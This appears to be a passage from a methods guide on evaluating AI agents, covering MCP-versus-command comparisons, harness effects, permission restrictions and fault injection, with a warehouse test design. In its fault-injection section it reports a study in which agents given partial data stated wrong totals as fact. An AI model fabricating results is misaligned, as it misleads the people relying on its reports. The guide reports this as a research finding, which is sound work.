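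*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a margin of 2 points to test whether different harnesses changed models' results on safety benchmarks. Only four of 12 comparisons were equivalent. Across the benchmarks, the effect of a harness called ReAct was both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin. Both can be true because a large enough study can detect a difference too small to matter.

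The choice of equivalence margin can decide the conclusion. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles and found detectable differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. It still classed the two languages as equivalent because its margin was 10 points. With a 2-point margin, a 4.8-point difference would not have counted as equivalent.

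## Comparing agents across interfaces to the same operations

In variants H, F, A and S, the notice moves from one service to another, and the interface changes with it. A tester may instead want to keep an operation on one service and change only how the environment presents it. For example, the agent could post the new total to the orders API by writing an HTTP request, calling a named MCP tool or typing a command. All three put the same number in the same database, but several other things usually change along with the interface, so a difference in success may not come from the interface alone.

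### What else changes with the interface

Suppose the tester adds an MCP server with a tool called `post_total` and compares it with the HTTP request:

| | HTTP request | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the operation | The agent assembles the address, header and body | One call with one argument does everything |
| Documentation | The agent opens `/docs` when it needs to | The harness usually sends the tool's description to the model at every step |
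| Login | The agent finds the token and sends it | The MCP server may hold the token itself |
| Validation | The API rejects a badly formatted amount | The MCP server may correct or reject it first |
| Error messages | The API's own text | Whatever the MCP server's author wrote |
| Harness | A shell is enough | The harness needs an MCP client |

If agents do better with the tool, they may do so only because they no longer have to find the token. The result can still help a company choose between the two interfaces as they stand, but it does not show that models handle MCP calls better than HTTP requests.

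Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *MCPWorld*, testing an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications, such as Visual Studio Code and Blender. The grader read signals from inside the applications, so it scored every configuration the same way.

| What the agent could use | Success on all tasks | Success on tasks that take a person more than ten steps |
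|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse, keyboard and shell commands | 70.65% | 35.56% |
| Only the applications' MCP tools | 53.23% | 40.00% |
| Both | 75.12% | 51.11% |

The agent did 17 points worse with only the MCP tools. However, this configuration removed the shell as well as the screen, and the tools did not cover everything the tasks required. Yan and colleagues attribute 48.42% of its failures to missing functions, which is about 23% of all its attempts and more than the whole 17-point gap. On the longest tasks, the agent did better with the MCP tools than with the screen and shell, but by only two tasks out of 45. The study is therefore better evidence about how complete these MCP servers were in 2025 than about how well a model uses MCP.

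### One list of operations, two notations

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, remove most of these differences with a method called MICA. It starts from a contract, which is a list of the operations available at the current moment, with their arguments and permitted values. Each step of a trial then works as follows:

1. MICA shows the contract to the model, either as MCP tools or as commands.
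2. The model answers in the same notation.
3. A decoder turns the answer into an operation and its arguments.
4. A shared program checks the operation and carries it out.
5. MICA reports the result, or the error, in the notation it used at the start.

For example, an agent that wants to go to the greenhouse writes one of these:

```
{"name": "scienceworld__go_to", "arguments": {"destination": "greenhouse"}}

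bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'
```

Both decode to the same operation, so the environment cannot react differently to them. Before the trials, Shi and colleagues checked that encoding and then decoding an operation left it unchanged in both notations. The model, starting state, task information and step limits were also the same.

In MICA's terminal-style interface, the agent writes one command at a time from a fixed list and cannot combine commands or write scripts. MICA therefore compares two ways of writing the same action, without giving the agent the extra capabilities of a real shell.

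The trials used three text environments: ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks; WebShop, a simulated shop; and ScienceWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments. None of them is a networked service, so the agents never had to log in or keep a connection open. The next table gives the scores with commands first and MCP second. The ALFWorld scores are success rates, while the scores for the other two include partial credit.

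| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

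Neither notation is better overall. Commands lead in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. Fifteen of the differences are smaller than 7 points, and with 100 or 134 tasks per environment, many of these could be chance. One clear exception is Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, which scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP, a gap far too large to be chance. On WebShop, however, the same model scored 4.9 points higher with MCP. A tester who used only one of these environments could have concluded that either notation suits this model better, depending on the environment.

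On ALFWorld, the environment or the decoder rejected 22.6% of Qwen3-14B's attempts whether it used commands or MCP, so the published error rates don't support malformed calls as the explanation for the gap. The notation must have affected something else, such as which valid actions the model chose or what it did after an error. Qwen3-14B also needed more model calls per task with MCP (57.1) than with commands (46.9).

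DeepSeek-v4-Flash has the best scores overall, and its scores never differ by more than 4 points between the notations. The large effect may therefore reflect a weakness of some smaller models, but six models are too few to establish this.

### Where two trials separate

A complete trial cannot show which part of an interface made the difference, because each action changes everything that follows. Shi and colleagues therefore also took 338 fixed moments from the environments and asked the models only for the next action. They varied three parts of the interface separately:

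- **Presentation** is how the model sees the available operations.
- **Expression** is the notation in which it has to answer.
- **Feedback** is how it sees earlier results and errors.

Each of the three parts can follow either MCP or the commands, which gives eight combinations. With eight answers per combination, the test produced 21,632 answers.

Expression often had the largest effect. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing only the expression from MCP to commands raised the share of unreadable answers from 1% to 87% when the presentation followed MCP, and from 0% to 89% when it followed the commands. The parts also interacted.

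These percentages are hard to reconcile with the complete trials. The average effect of expression for this model was 84.4 points, which is only possible if at least 60% of answers were also unreadable in the version with commands throughout. In complete trials with that version, only 5.7% of the model's attempts failed for any reason. The fixed-moment test used a higher temperature and rewrote the earlier history in a standard form, and either could have made the answers worse. The test can help identify which part of an interface deserves attention, but its error rates do not apply to normal use.

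Shi and colleagues paired each complete MCP trial with the command trial for the same model and task, then looked for the first step at which the two differed in the chosen operation, any failure, the outcome or the recovery. Differences in wording did not count if both answers decoded to the same operation. Of 2,004 pairs, 1,889 (94.3%) differed, usually near the start and mostly because the agents chose different operations.

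One pair of trials shows how a detail of notation can lead to failure. The task was to find a men's dress shirt. In the command trial, the agent put the search text in single quotation marks, so the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early and the decoder rejected the command. The agent searched again without the apostrophe, continued along a different path and ran out of steps. The MCP trial didn't have this problem and succeeded. In another pair, about growing an orange plant, the agents began choosing different operations early on, later chose the same operation again, and both succeeded.

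The study does not report how often two MCP trials of the same task separate, so the 94.3% figure has no baseline. The models ran at temperature 0, but identical trials can still take different paths. If, for example, 80% of MCP pairs separated, most of the separation would occur even without a change in notation.

Shi and colleagues also tested a repair method called DART. After certain failures, it prompts the model to choose an operation in a neutral format and then write exactly that operation in the required notation. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and notation. In one trial, the quoting rules had removed the inch marks from a pillow size, and DART restored them without changing the model's choice. Some of the gains may not come from better notation, though, because DART also gives the model another chance to choose its action.

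### When the harness matters more

MICA keeps the program around the model, or harness, fixed, but Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) varied it in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. They ran one task in seven harnesses with five models, though not in every combination. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. It worked either through GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, or through a shell with GitHub's command-line program. The researchers graded the final state of the repository.

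The harness had the larger effect on input token use. With commands only, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in a small harness called pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, or 28 times as many. These medians cover different models, but the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also used 17.6 times as many tokens in qwen-code as in Tau, another small harness. Five of the harnesses support MCP, which allowed 13 direct comparisons between MCP and commands with the same model. Runs with MCP used 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as runs with commands, with a median ratio of 0.93. Repeated runs of an identical setup typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be ordinary variation.

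The title's claim does not extend to success rates. In the main experiment, 16 of 19 runs succeeded with each interface, and in later repetitions 25 of 29 did. The observed rates were equal, but the samples are too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

Part of the harness effect may come from how each harness presents tools to the model. Four of the harnesses sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request and used a median of 216,986 tokens with MCP. Hermes sent seven, including one for a tool that looks up the others, and used 70,836. Alier Forment and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, since Hermes differs from the other harnesses in more ways than this. Still, two testers who both report "the MCP result" may have given the model very different amounts of text.

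The study covers a single task on a service with a good command-line program, and most configurations with hosted models ran only once. Commands would probably do worse on a service without such a program. The study and MICA together suggest that a tester should run both interfaces in more than one harness before attributing a result to the interface.

### The interface assigned and the interface used

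An agent that has an MCP server available may not use it. In an earlier experiment with a public repository, Alier Forment and colleagues attached the server in 21 runs and confirmed each time that it was connected. They then looked at the tool calls:

| What the agent used | Runs |
|---|---|
| Only the MCP tools | 6 |
| Only shell commands | 6 |
| Both | 6 |
| No tools | 3 |

Four runs, which must overlap with these groups, bypassed both interfaces and sent HTTP requests to GitHub's API. An instruction to use the assigned interface made little difference. Removing the credentials that the agent needed for the other routes worked better, and the researchers did this in the main experiment. All 25 command-line runs with recorded calls then used only the command line. With MCP, 11 of 17 runs used only the MCP tools, four also used other tools, and two never called an MCP tool.

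Testers should therefore report two things for each variant: the success rate of all the trials assigned to it, and the share of those trials in which the agent used the assigned interface. It is tempting to keep only the trials in which the agent did as intended, but this can reverse the result. Suppose the warehouse agent has both the `post_total` tool and a shell, and some agents turn to the shell after an error from the tool:

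| Group | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned MCP, used only MCP | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Assigned MCP, changed to the shell | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All assigned MCP | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All assigned the shell | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Agents assigned MCP did 6 points worse. Dropping the 40 trials in which the agent switched to the shell makes MCP appear 10 points better, because it removes most of the trials in which MCP caused trouble. Medical researchers likewise compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some did not take it.

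The full comparison measures what happens when a company offers the tool but still lets the agent use the shell. To measure the effect of using the tool, the tester has to block other ways of performing the same operations and check the logs to confirm that the agent didn't find one anyway. Even then, a tool that the agent never calls can affect the result, because its description takes up space in the model's context.

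The logs should also show that the assigned interface worked. In one configuration, a mistake in a settings file gave the MCP server the name of a credential instead of its value, and GitHub refused every call. The agent mentioned this in its closing message, but otherwise the run looked like an ordinary failure. With the run counted that way, failed runs accounted for more than 40% of MCP spending. After the researchers corrected the setting and repeated the run, the share was 12.9%.

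### Familiar names

Two versions of the same protocol can also produce different results. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed actions in 16 environments without changing what they do. Their method, PIPE, replaces each name with either a synonym or a meaningless symbol. The agent still gets a full description of what each action does.

Some models are trained on recordings of successful trials, usually by a stronger model. Such a model may learn what an action does, or it may only learn to repeat a familiar word. You can't tell which from its success rate with the original action names. On WebShop, AgentLM-14b, a model trained this way, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. Another trained agent kept writing `click` after the shop's `click` action was renamed `press`, even though the environment replied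 each time that it should use `press`.

Scores usually changed much less for models without this training, with exceptions such as GPT-5-mini, which scored 36.2 on WebShop with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and only 1.25 with symbols. Training did not always cause a collapse. After training on a different set of recordings, Qwen3-8B scored 86.41 on another version of WebShop with the original names, and 80.43 and 84.71 with the new names.

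Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names at once and counted which they used. For *K* tasks, with *o* calls to the original name and *s* calls to the synonym in each task, they define Interface Reliance as:

IR = exp{(1/*K*) × Σ log[(*o* + 1)/(*s* + 1)]}

A value of 1 means no preference on average, and a higher value means the agent prefers the original name. On ALFWorld, the value was 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 15.50 for the AgentLM model with 13 billion parameters. The same AgentLM model had a value of 1.00 on WebShop, even though AgentLM models fail there when the original names are missing. A task in which the agent uses neither name also adds a ratio of 1, so a value near 1 does not prove that the agent can work with either name. A tester should also check the success rates under both sets of names.

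Training can reduce this dependence. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) replaces tool names with neutral ones such as `function_01`, so the model has to read the descriptions. During training, the model sees each task with two tool lists that differ in names and order, one of which also contains inferior copies of the tools. A penalty applies when the model gives equivalent tools different probabilities in the two lists. If *p* and *q* are these probabilities, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they agree. After training, an adapter gives incoming tools neutral names and translates the model's calls back, so the real services don't have to change.

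The researchers then tested changes that the models had not seen in training, such as misspelled requests, misleading extra tools, and a cheaper equivalent of a familiar tool. The average accuracy under these changes was:

| Training and names | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Standard training, neutral names | 49.5% | 73.4% |
| Training on varied tool lists, neutral names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
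| The same, with the consistency penalty | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the neutral names and the varied tool lists. The penalty adds 1.9 and 1.0 points, but each configuration had only one training run, so some of that gain could be chance. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests involved a single turn.

The method made a larger difference for AgentLM-7B on WebShop. Renaming `search` and `click` to `find` and `press` reduced the original model's score from 78.9 to 5.5, while the retrained model scored 76.0 with the synonyms. The original model also reached 75.7 when the adapter gave it neutral names, so unfamiliar names alone cannot explain the drop to 5.5. Both models scored zero when the two names were swapped so that each described the other action.

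A tester comparing MCP with commands should therefore use the same words in both, such as `post_total` and `post-total`. A second MCP variant with different names is also worth running. If changing the names alone shifts the success rate by 10 points, a 10-point difference between MCP and differently named commands may be unrelated to the protocol.

### A matched comparison for the warehouse

The tester can apply MICA's method to the warehouse by writing one list of operations and putting a shared program between the agent and the four services. Some of the operations could look like this:

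| Operation | MCP tool and arguments | Command | What the shared program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a notice | `read_notice`, `{"service": "batch"}` | `warehouse read-notice --service batch` | Opens `notice.txt` on the batch host over SSH |
| Change the price list | `set_price_list`, `{"file": "pl-07.csv"}` | `warehouse set-price-list --file pl-07.csv` | Edits one line of the settings |
| Run the job | `run_job`, `{}` | `warehouse run-job` | Starts the job and returns its output |
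| Post the total | `post_total`, `{"amount": "51750"}` | `warehouse post-total --amount 51750` | Sends the amount and the token to the orders API |

The shared program holds the SSH key, the wiki login and the token. The agent has no general shell and no direct connection to the services, so it can only use the assigned interface. Before the trials, the tester sends every operation through both notations and checks that the resulting requests and changes are identical. Error messages should contain the same facts in both notations and differ only in layout, which is part of the factor being tested.

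The tester then runs each task once with MCP, once with commands and once more with MCP. Comparing the two MCP trials is a null test and provides the baseline that MICA lacks.

To find out which part of the interface matters, the tester can save the agent's context at a few steps in these trials, such as the step after it reads the price list's name, and sample the model's next answer under different combinations of notation. With five saved steps, eight combinations and eight answers for each combination at each step, this takes 320 model calls for one task. Some of the steps should come from successful trials without errors. The combinations that use one notation throughout should fail about as often as they do in complete trials. If they don't, the test has changed something besides the notation.

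This design compares MCP with commands, but it cannot compare HTTP, files, an API and SSH. None of the five studies in this section compares those four either. The shared program handles much of what makes these interfaces different, including cookies, tokens and remote sessions, and it hides incidental cues such as file times and login messages. Matching the four interfaces completely would remove the differences a tester wants to compare.

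The shared operations can still serve as a reference. The tester runs H and S twice, once with the real interfaces and once with the shared operations, using the same harness and model. The results might be:

| How the agent works | H | S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the real interfaces | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Through the shared operations | 78% | 76% | −2 points |

With the shared operations, the agent reads the notice in the same way in H and S, and only the name of the service differs. The remaining 2 points could come from that name, for instance if the agent trusts a notice from the wiki more than one from the batch host. The other 8 points come from using web pages in one variant and a remote shell in the other. Because the 8-point figure is a difference between two differences, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single comparison, so the tester needs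 roughly twice as much data for the same precision.

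## Restricting permissions and injecting faults

A tester can also leave the task as it is and change what the services allow or how reliably they respond. These changes require different skills from the agent. If a command fails because the account lacks permission, it will fail again on a retry, so the agent has to find another method that the rules allow. Retrying is usually the right response when a server is briefly overloaded.

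### What restrictions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect of restrictions with a tool called Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 bundles on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three policies, with three valid trials per bundle, task and policy, or 9,612 in all. Each policy adds to the one before:

- **Control:** The agent has administrator rights, an open internet connection and write access to all files.
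- **Ordinary user:** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** The agent can also reach only 205 listed internet domains and its model provider, and can write only to its working folder and a few others. It has no way to gain further privileges.

These rules are the factor being tested, unlike the isolation that protects outside systems. Linux enforces them, and the agent learns of them only through ordinary errors such as "read-only file system". Before each trial, a program checks that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones still work. If a check fails, the researchers discard the environment and start a new one, so the agent isn't marked down for a broken policy.

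Every bundle succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy. Five of the 12 show the range:

| Bundle | Control | Ordinary user | Strictest | Rise in cost, control to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
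| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |

The losses range from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 also had by far the largest rise in cost, so a tester who looked only at success would underestimate the policy's effect on it. Most of the extra failures on solvable tasks were timeouts (about 59%) or wrong solutions (37%), and agents rarely gave up early. A longer time limit might therefore reduce the measured loss.

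Davidovich and colleagues present these results as a spread rather than a ranking because they have only three trials per cell and no confidence intervals. Based on the published variation between repetitions, Claude Sonnet 5's loss has a standard error of about 2 points, which doesn't include variation between tasks. The 0.3-point difference between its loss and GPT-5.6 Luna's is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the 11-point difference between its loss and Grok 4.5's is too large to be explained by variation between repetitions alone.

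### Impossible tasks and mistaken graders

A restriction can make a task impossible, and failing that task then doesn't measure the agent's skill. Davidovich and colleagues therefore ran every task's reference solution under the strictest policy. The solutions still passed on 50 tasks. They failed on another 32, but the researchers wrote different solutions for those tasks that follow the policy, so 82 tasks are solvable under the policy.

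The other seven are impossible by design. Six require the agent to write to a location that the policy makes read-only, and one requires a file from a website that is not on the list. Even so, 13 trials passed the website task under the strictest policy. Its grader checks only for the right number, which the models may have memorised.

Five graders had the opposite fault and could reject correct work. One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest policy, agents built it in their working folder, but the grader didn't check there, so all 36 trials failed. After the researchers made the grader accept this folder too, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% under the control policy. A similar repair raised another task from 0% to 19.4%, and repairs to the other three graders changed nothing. The original SQLite grader was wrong mainly in one variant, so it created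 most of the difference in that task's pass rates, which is the unequal grader error described earlier.

Averaging the success rates of the 12 bundles shows how much these faults matter:

| Tasks and graders | Control | Ordinary user | Strictest | Loss, control to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 tasks, original graders | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 14.3 points |
| 82 solvable tasks, original graders | 72.5% | 65.6% | 63.9% | 8.6 points |
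| 82 solvable tasks, repaired graders | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 7.4 points |

The last row comes from the paper's analysis of failures, and its figures match what the repaired graders would give. The remaining loss of 7.4 points is about half the original. A developer who wants to know how well agents adapt to restrictions should use this figure. A company that plans to apply this policy to similar work should also count the impossible tasks, because it will face them too. Including them gives a loss of about 13 points with the repaired graders.

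Running the reference solutions under the restrictions also showed where agents would struggle, and a tester can do this before paying for any agent trials. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, although the two groups were about equally hard without restrictions.

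### What the three policies can separate

The step from control to ordinary user changes only the account's rights, apart from a firewall rule that protects the test platform. A tester can therefore attribute the resulting loss to the missing administrator rights. On the solvable tasks, this step accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost.

The next step changes the network, files and privileges together, and Davidovich and colleagues attribute its effect only to the three changes combined. The loss of administrator rights may already have broken the tasks that the network and file limits would break, so the remaining 1.8 points may understate the effect of those limits. To separate the effects of the two limits, a tester could give every agent an ordinary account and run four combinations: neither limit, only the network limit, only the file limit, and both.

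The researchers also checked whether the model providers' safety filters, which can interrupt a trial, had confounded the results. The filters flagged 28 trials in the control condition, 41 with an ordinary account and 29 under the strictest policy, so they are unlikely to explain the overall loss.

The main comparison cannot separate a model from its harness, because each model ran in only one. Davidovich and colleagues therefore exchanged the harnesses of two models:

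| Model and harness | Control | Strictest | Loss | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 points | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 points | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 points | 9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | 13.9 points | 18% |

Without any restrictions, moving GPT-5.6 Luna to Grok Build cut its success rate from 71.9% to 34.5%, about twice the largest loss that the strictest policy caused in any bundle. That policy lowers Luna's success rate by fewer points in Grok Build, where Luna has fewer successes to lose, but it removes almost the same share of them. Grok 4.5 loses about twice as much in Codex as in Grok Build, both in points and as a share of its successes. Its small loss in the main comparison therefore depends on the pairing with Grok Build, not on the model alone.

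### Four kinds of fault

Fault injection means making a service fail on purpose, in a controlled way. Four kinds of fault are especially useful in a multi-service environment:

| Fault | Example in the warehouse | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | The orders API returns 503, "service unavailable" | Wait and try again |
| Delay | A wiki page takes 40 seconds to load | Wait longer before giving up |
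| Stale data | The wiki shows an old notice that names `pl-13.csv` | Check the date and reload the page |
| Partial failure | The orders API returns 30 of the 50 orders on a page, with a success code | Count the orders |

Agents tend to handle visible errors better than plausible wrong data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks with files, databases, a local web server and a shell. Across four models, agents given partial data stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the system denied access instead, agents did this in only 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% they admitted that they had no result or gave no answer.

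The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports the same pattern, with five agent configurations handling about nine in ten execution errors but fewer than half of the data-quality faults. The warehouse grader would give the same result whether the agent invented a total or reported its failure, so the tester should also record whether the agent's closing message admits the problem.

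A partial failure can also occur after an action has taken effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied programs that changed a record but received the confirmation late or not at all. In 100 such trials, simple programs repeated the action in 66, while one that kept a log and checked the target's records repeated none. Xu replayed recorded model responses, so these results reflect the behavior of the surrounding program, not an agent's ability to recover.

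### Why random faults break the pairing

The simplest way to inject faults is to let each call fail with a fixed probability, as ClawEnvKit does with a quarter of its calls. But an agent that makes more calls then meets more faults. If each call fails with probability *r*, the chance of at least one fault in *m* calls is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

With *r* at 10%, an agent that makes five calls to the faulty service in variant H has a 41% chance of encountering at least one fault. If it makes ten calls in variant S, the chance is 65%. The agent would do worse in S even if it handled faults equally well in both variants, and the tester might blame the remote shell for the difference.

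Using the same random seed in both variants doesn't ensure that their trials get the same faults. Once two trials take different paths, a fault planned for the seventh call may hit a wiki page in one and the final post to the orders API in the other. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seeds to make its faults repeatable, but each seed depends on both the step number and the method being tested, so two methods may still get different faults.

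*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret the results of random faults. In 1,280 trials, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o worked on simulated scheduling, travel, customer-support and shopping tasks using either ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, or Reflexion, which also has the agent review its own failures. When about 17.5% of calls failed, success fell by 7.5 points with ReAct and 10.0 with Reflexion.

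ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, handles faults better, but the two designs faced different numbers of faults, possibly of different kinds and at different times. Even if the faults had been the same, a gap this small could be due to chance.

A further experiment injected one type of fault at a time, with 80 trials for each type. Success was 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits, compared with 96.25% for a mixture. Gupta calls rate limits the most harmful, but they led to only two fewer successes than the mixture.

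### Tying a fault to a particular call

A controlled comparison needs a rule that identifies the same event in every trial. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies where each fault occurs, which input or call number triggers it, and what it changes. Kaynar and colleagues name a tool and part of its argument, and the fault affects the first call that matches. A fault set for one file therefore still affects that file if the agent reads five others first.

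The rule should also cover retries. Kaynar and colleagues give each retry after a temporary fault a 50% chance of success, so two agents that behave identically can get different results. A fixed number of failures is better for paired variants, such as two failed attempts followed by a success.

Even a carefully targeted fault may have no effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The partial-data fault was triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. The 38.3% rate for partial data includes such runs, so it probably understates the rate when data is really missing.

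*WAREX* applies this kind of rule to websites. Its proxy sits between the agent and the site and can change, say, the third request for a particular address. The researchers ran GPT-4o agents on WebArena, on copies of well-known sites in a benchmark called REAL, and on live sites in one called WebVoyager:

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
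| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, with an instruction to refresh the page | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |

The success rates are low by current standards, but adding the instruction to refresh showed that the same fault can have very different effects. The instruction restored almost all of the lost success on WebVoyager, so the agent there could handle the error once it knew what to do, but it did not help at all on REAL. A drop in success after a fault may therefore come from a missing instruction, which a tester can easily check by adding one.

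The effect of a delay also depends on the program that controls the browser. Delays of more than 5 seconds noticeably hurt the agents that used Playwright, while the agent that used Selenium declined only after 30 seconds. The agents worked on different sites, so the programs may not explain the whole gap, but a delay can test the program's time limit more than how long the agent itself would wait.

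The researchers also ran each benchmark without the proxy. Success was about the same, but trials took roughly 10% longer with it. A tester should therefore keep the proxy in the fault-free variant as well, or Δ will include the extra time.

### When stress reverses a ranking

Faults can change which of two options looks better. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, compared two controllers, which are rules for managing many agent runs at once. Controller A discards invalid or outdated runs. Controller B changes the number of parallel runs when too many are waiting for the grader. The score measures how much reward the runs collect over time, and these are the results with one of the two programs that served the model:

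| Setting | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0519 | 0.0451 |
| Medium stress | 0.0351 | 0.0449 |

Stress cut A's score by about a third and left B's almost unchanged, so B moved ahead of A. This reversal occurred in all 12 combinations of two serving programs, two random seeds and three budgets.

All 12 reversals use the same nine web tasks, so they are not independent confirmations. The paper doesn't quantify the stress. Its clean setting seems to rely on replayed web sessions while the stressed one is live, so stress may not be the only difference. The study compares controllers, so it does not show that agents change rank as readily. In Boundary-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points in the control condition and trails it by 0.7 under the strictest policy, but both gaps are small enough to be chance.

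### A permission variant of the warehouse

Variant P is variant H with one permission removed. In H, `ops` can create files in `/srv/invoice`, the job's folder on the batch host. In P it can't, but it can still read the folder, change the contents of the settings file and start the job. The restriction doesn't affect the job, which runs under its own account.

This small change can matter because some common ways of editing a file create another file in the same folder. The command `sed -i` writes a new copy there, and a careful agent may want to save a backup there before editing. Both fail in P with "Permission denied". The task remains solvable, but a reference solution that uses `sed -i` would fail, so the tester would have to write one that works within the permissions.

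The manipulation check runs as `ops` before each trial:

| Operation | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in `/srv/invoice` | Works | Fails |
| Open the settings file for writing | Works | Works |
| Read the API token | Works | Works |

The check then deletes its test file and restores the folder's modification time. The tester uses a spare copy of each variant to confirm that `ops` can start the job, because starting it in the real one would add an entry to the job's record.

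After the trial, the tester counts the refusals in the transcript. Under the strictest policy in Boundary-Bench, only 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records contain a refused action. If refusals are as rare in P, a small Δ may mean only that few agents tried to create a file. The tester should report the share of trials with a refusal but keep every trial, because an agent that checks the permissions first and avoids creating a file has also responded to the restriction.

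### A fault variant of the warehouse

Variant E is the same as variant H except that one reply is lost. Both variants have a proxy in front of the orders API. In E, the first time the agent posts a total, the proxy forwards the request, waits until the API has stored the total, and then returns a 504 "gateway timeout" error instead of the API's reply. Every other request works normally.

The instruction tells the agent to post the total once, and the grader fails a trial with two posts. The agent can find out what happened by requesting the orders again, because the reply includes the recorded total. However, an agent that simply stops after the error also passes, since the API already has the right total. The tester therefore needs a companion variant in which the proxy returns the same 504 but never passes the first request on:

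| What the agent does after the 504 | Variant E: total stored | Companion: total not stored |
|---|---|---|
| Posts again at once | Fails | Passes |
| Stops | Passes | Fails |
| Checks the recorded total, then posts only if necessary | Passes | Passes |

Only an agent that checks first can succeed reliably in both.

The manipulation check uses the proxy's log, the API's database and the transcript to confirm that the fault affected only the first post, that the API had by then stored the total in E but not in the companion, and that the agent received the 504. The last point needs checking because some HTTP programs retry automatically, which could hide the error from the agent. Xu had to run extra trials because the original records could not distinguish a lost reply from a delayed one.

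If the fault did not occur, the tester reruns the trial when the agent posted a total and keeps it when the agent did not, as with a missing notice.

The proxy should mark the fault only in its own log. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds a header to each injected reply, which keeps people from mistaking the reply for a real error. But the warehouse agent could print the header and recognise the fault as artificial.

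The harness may also cause a second post. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call from the context before the next attempt made small models 2.6 times as likely to repeat the call exactly. If a bundle often posts twice in E, the tester should run the variant with the same model in another harness before concluding that the model does not check its work.

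## What the results show about an agent's competence

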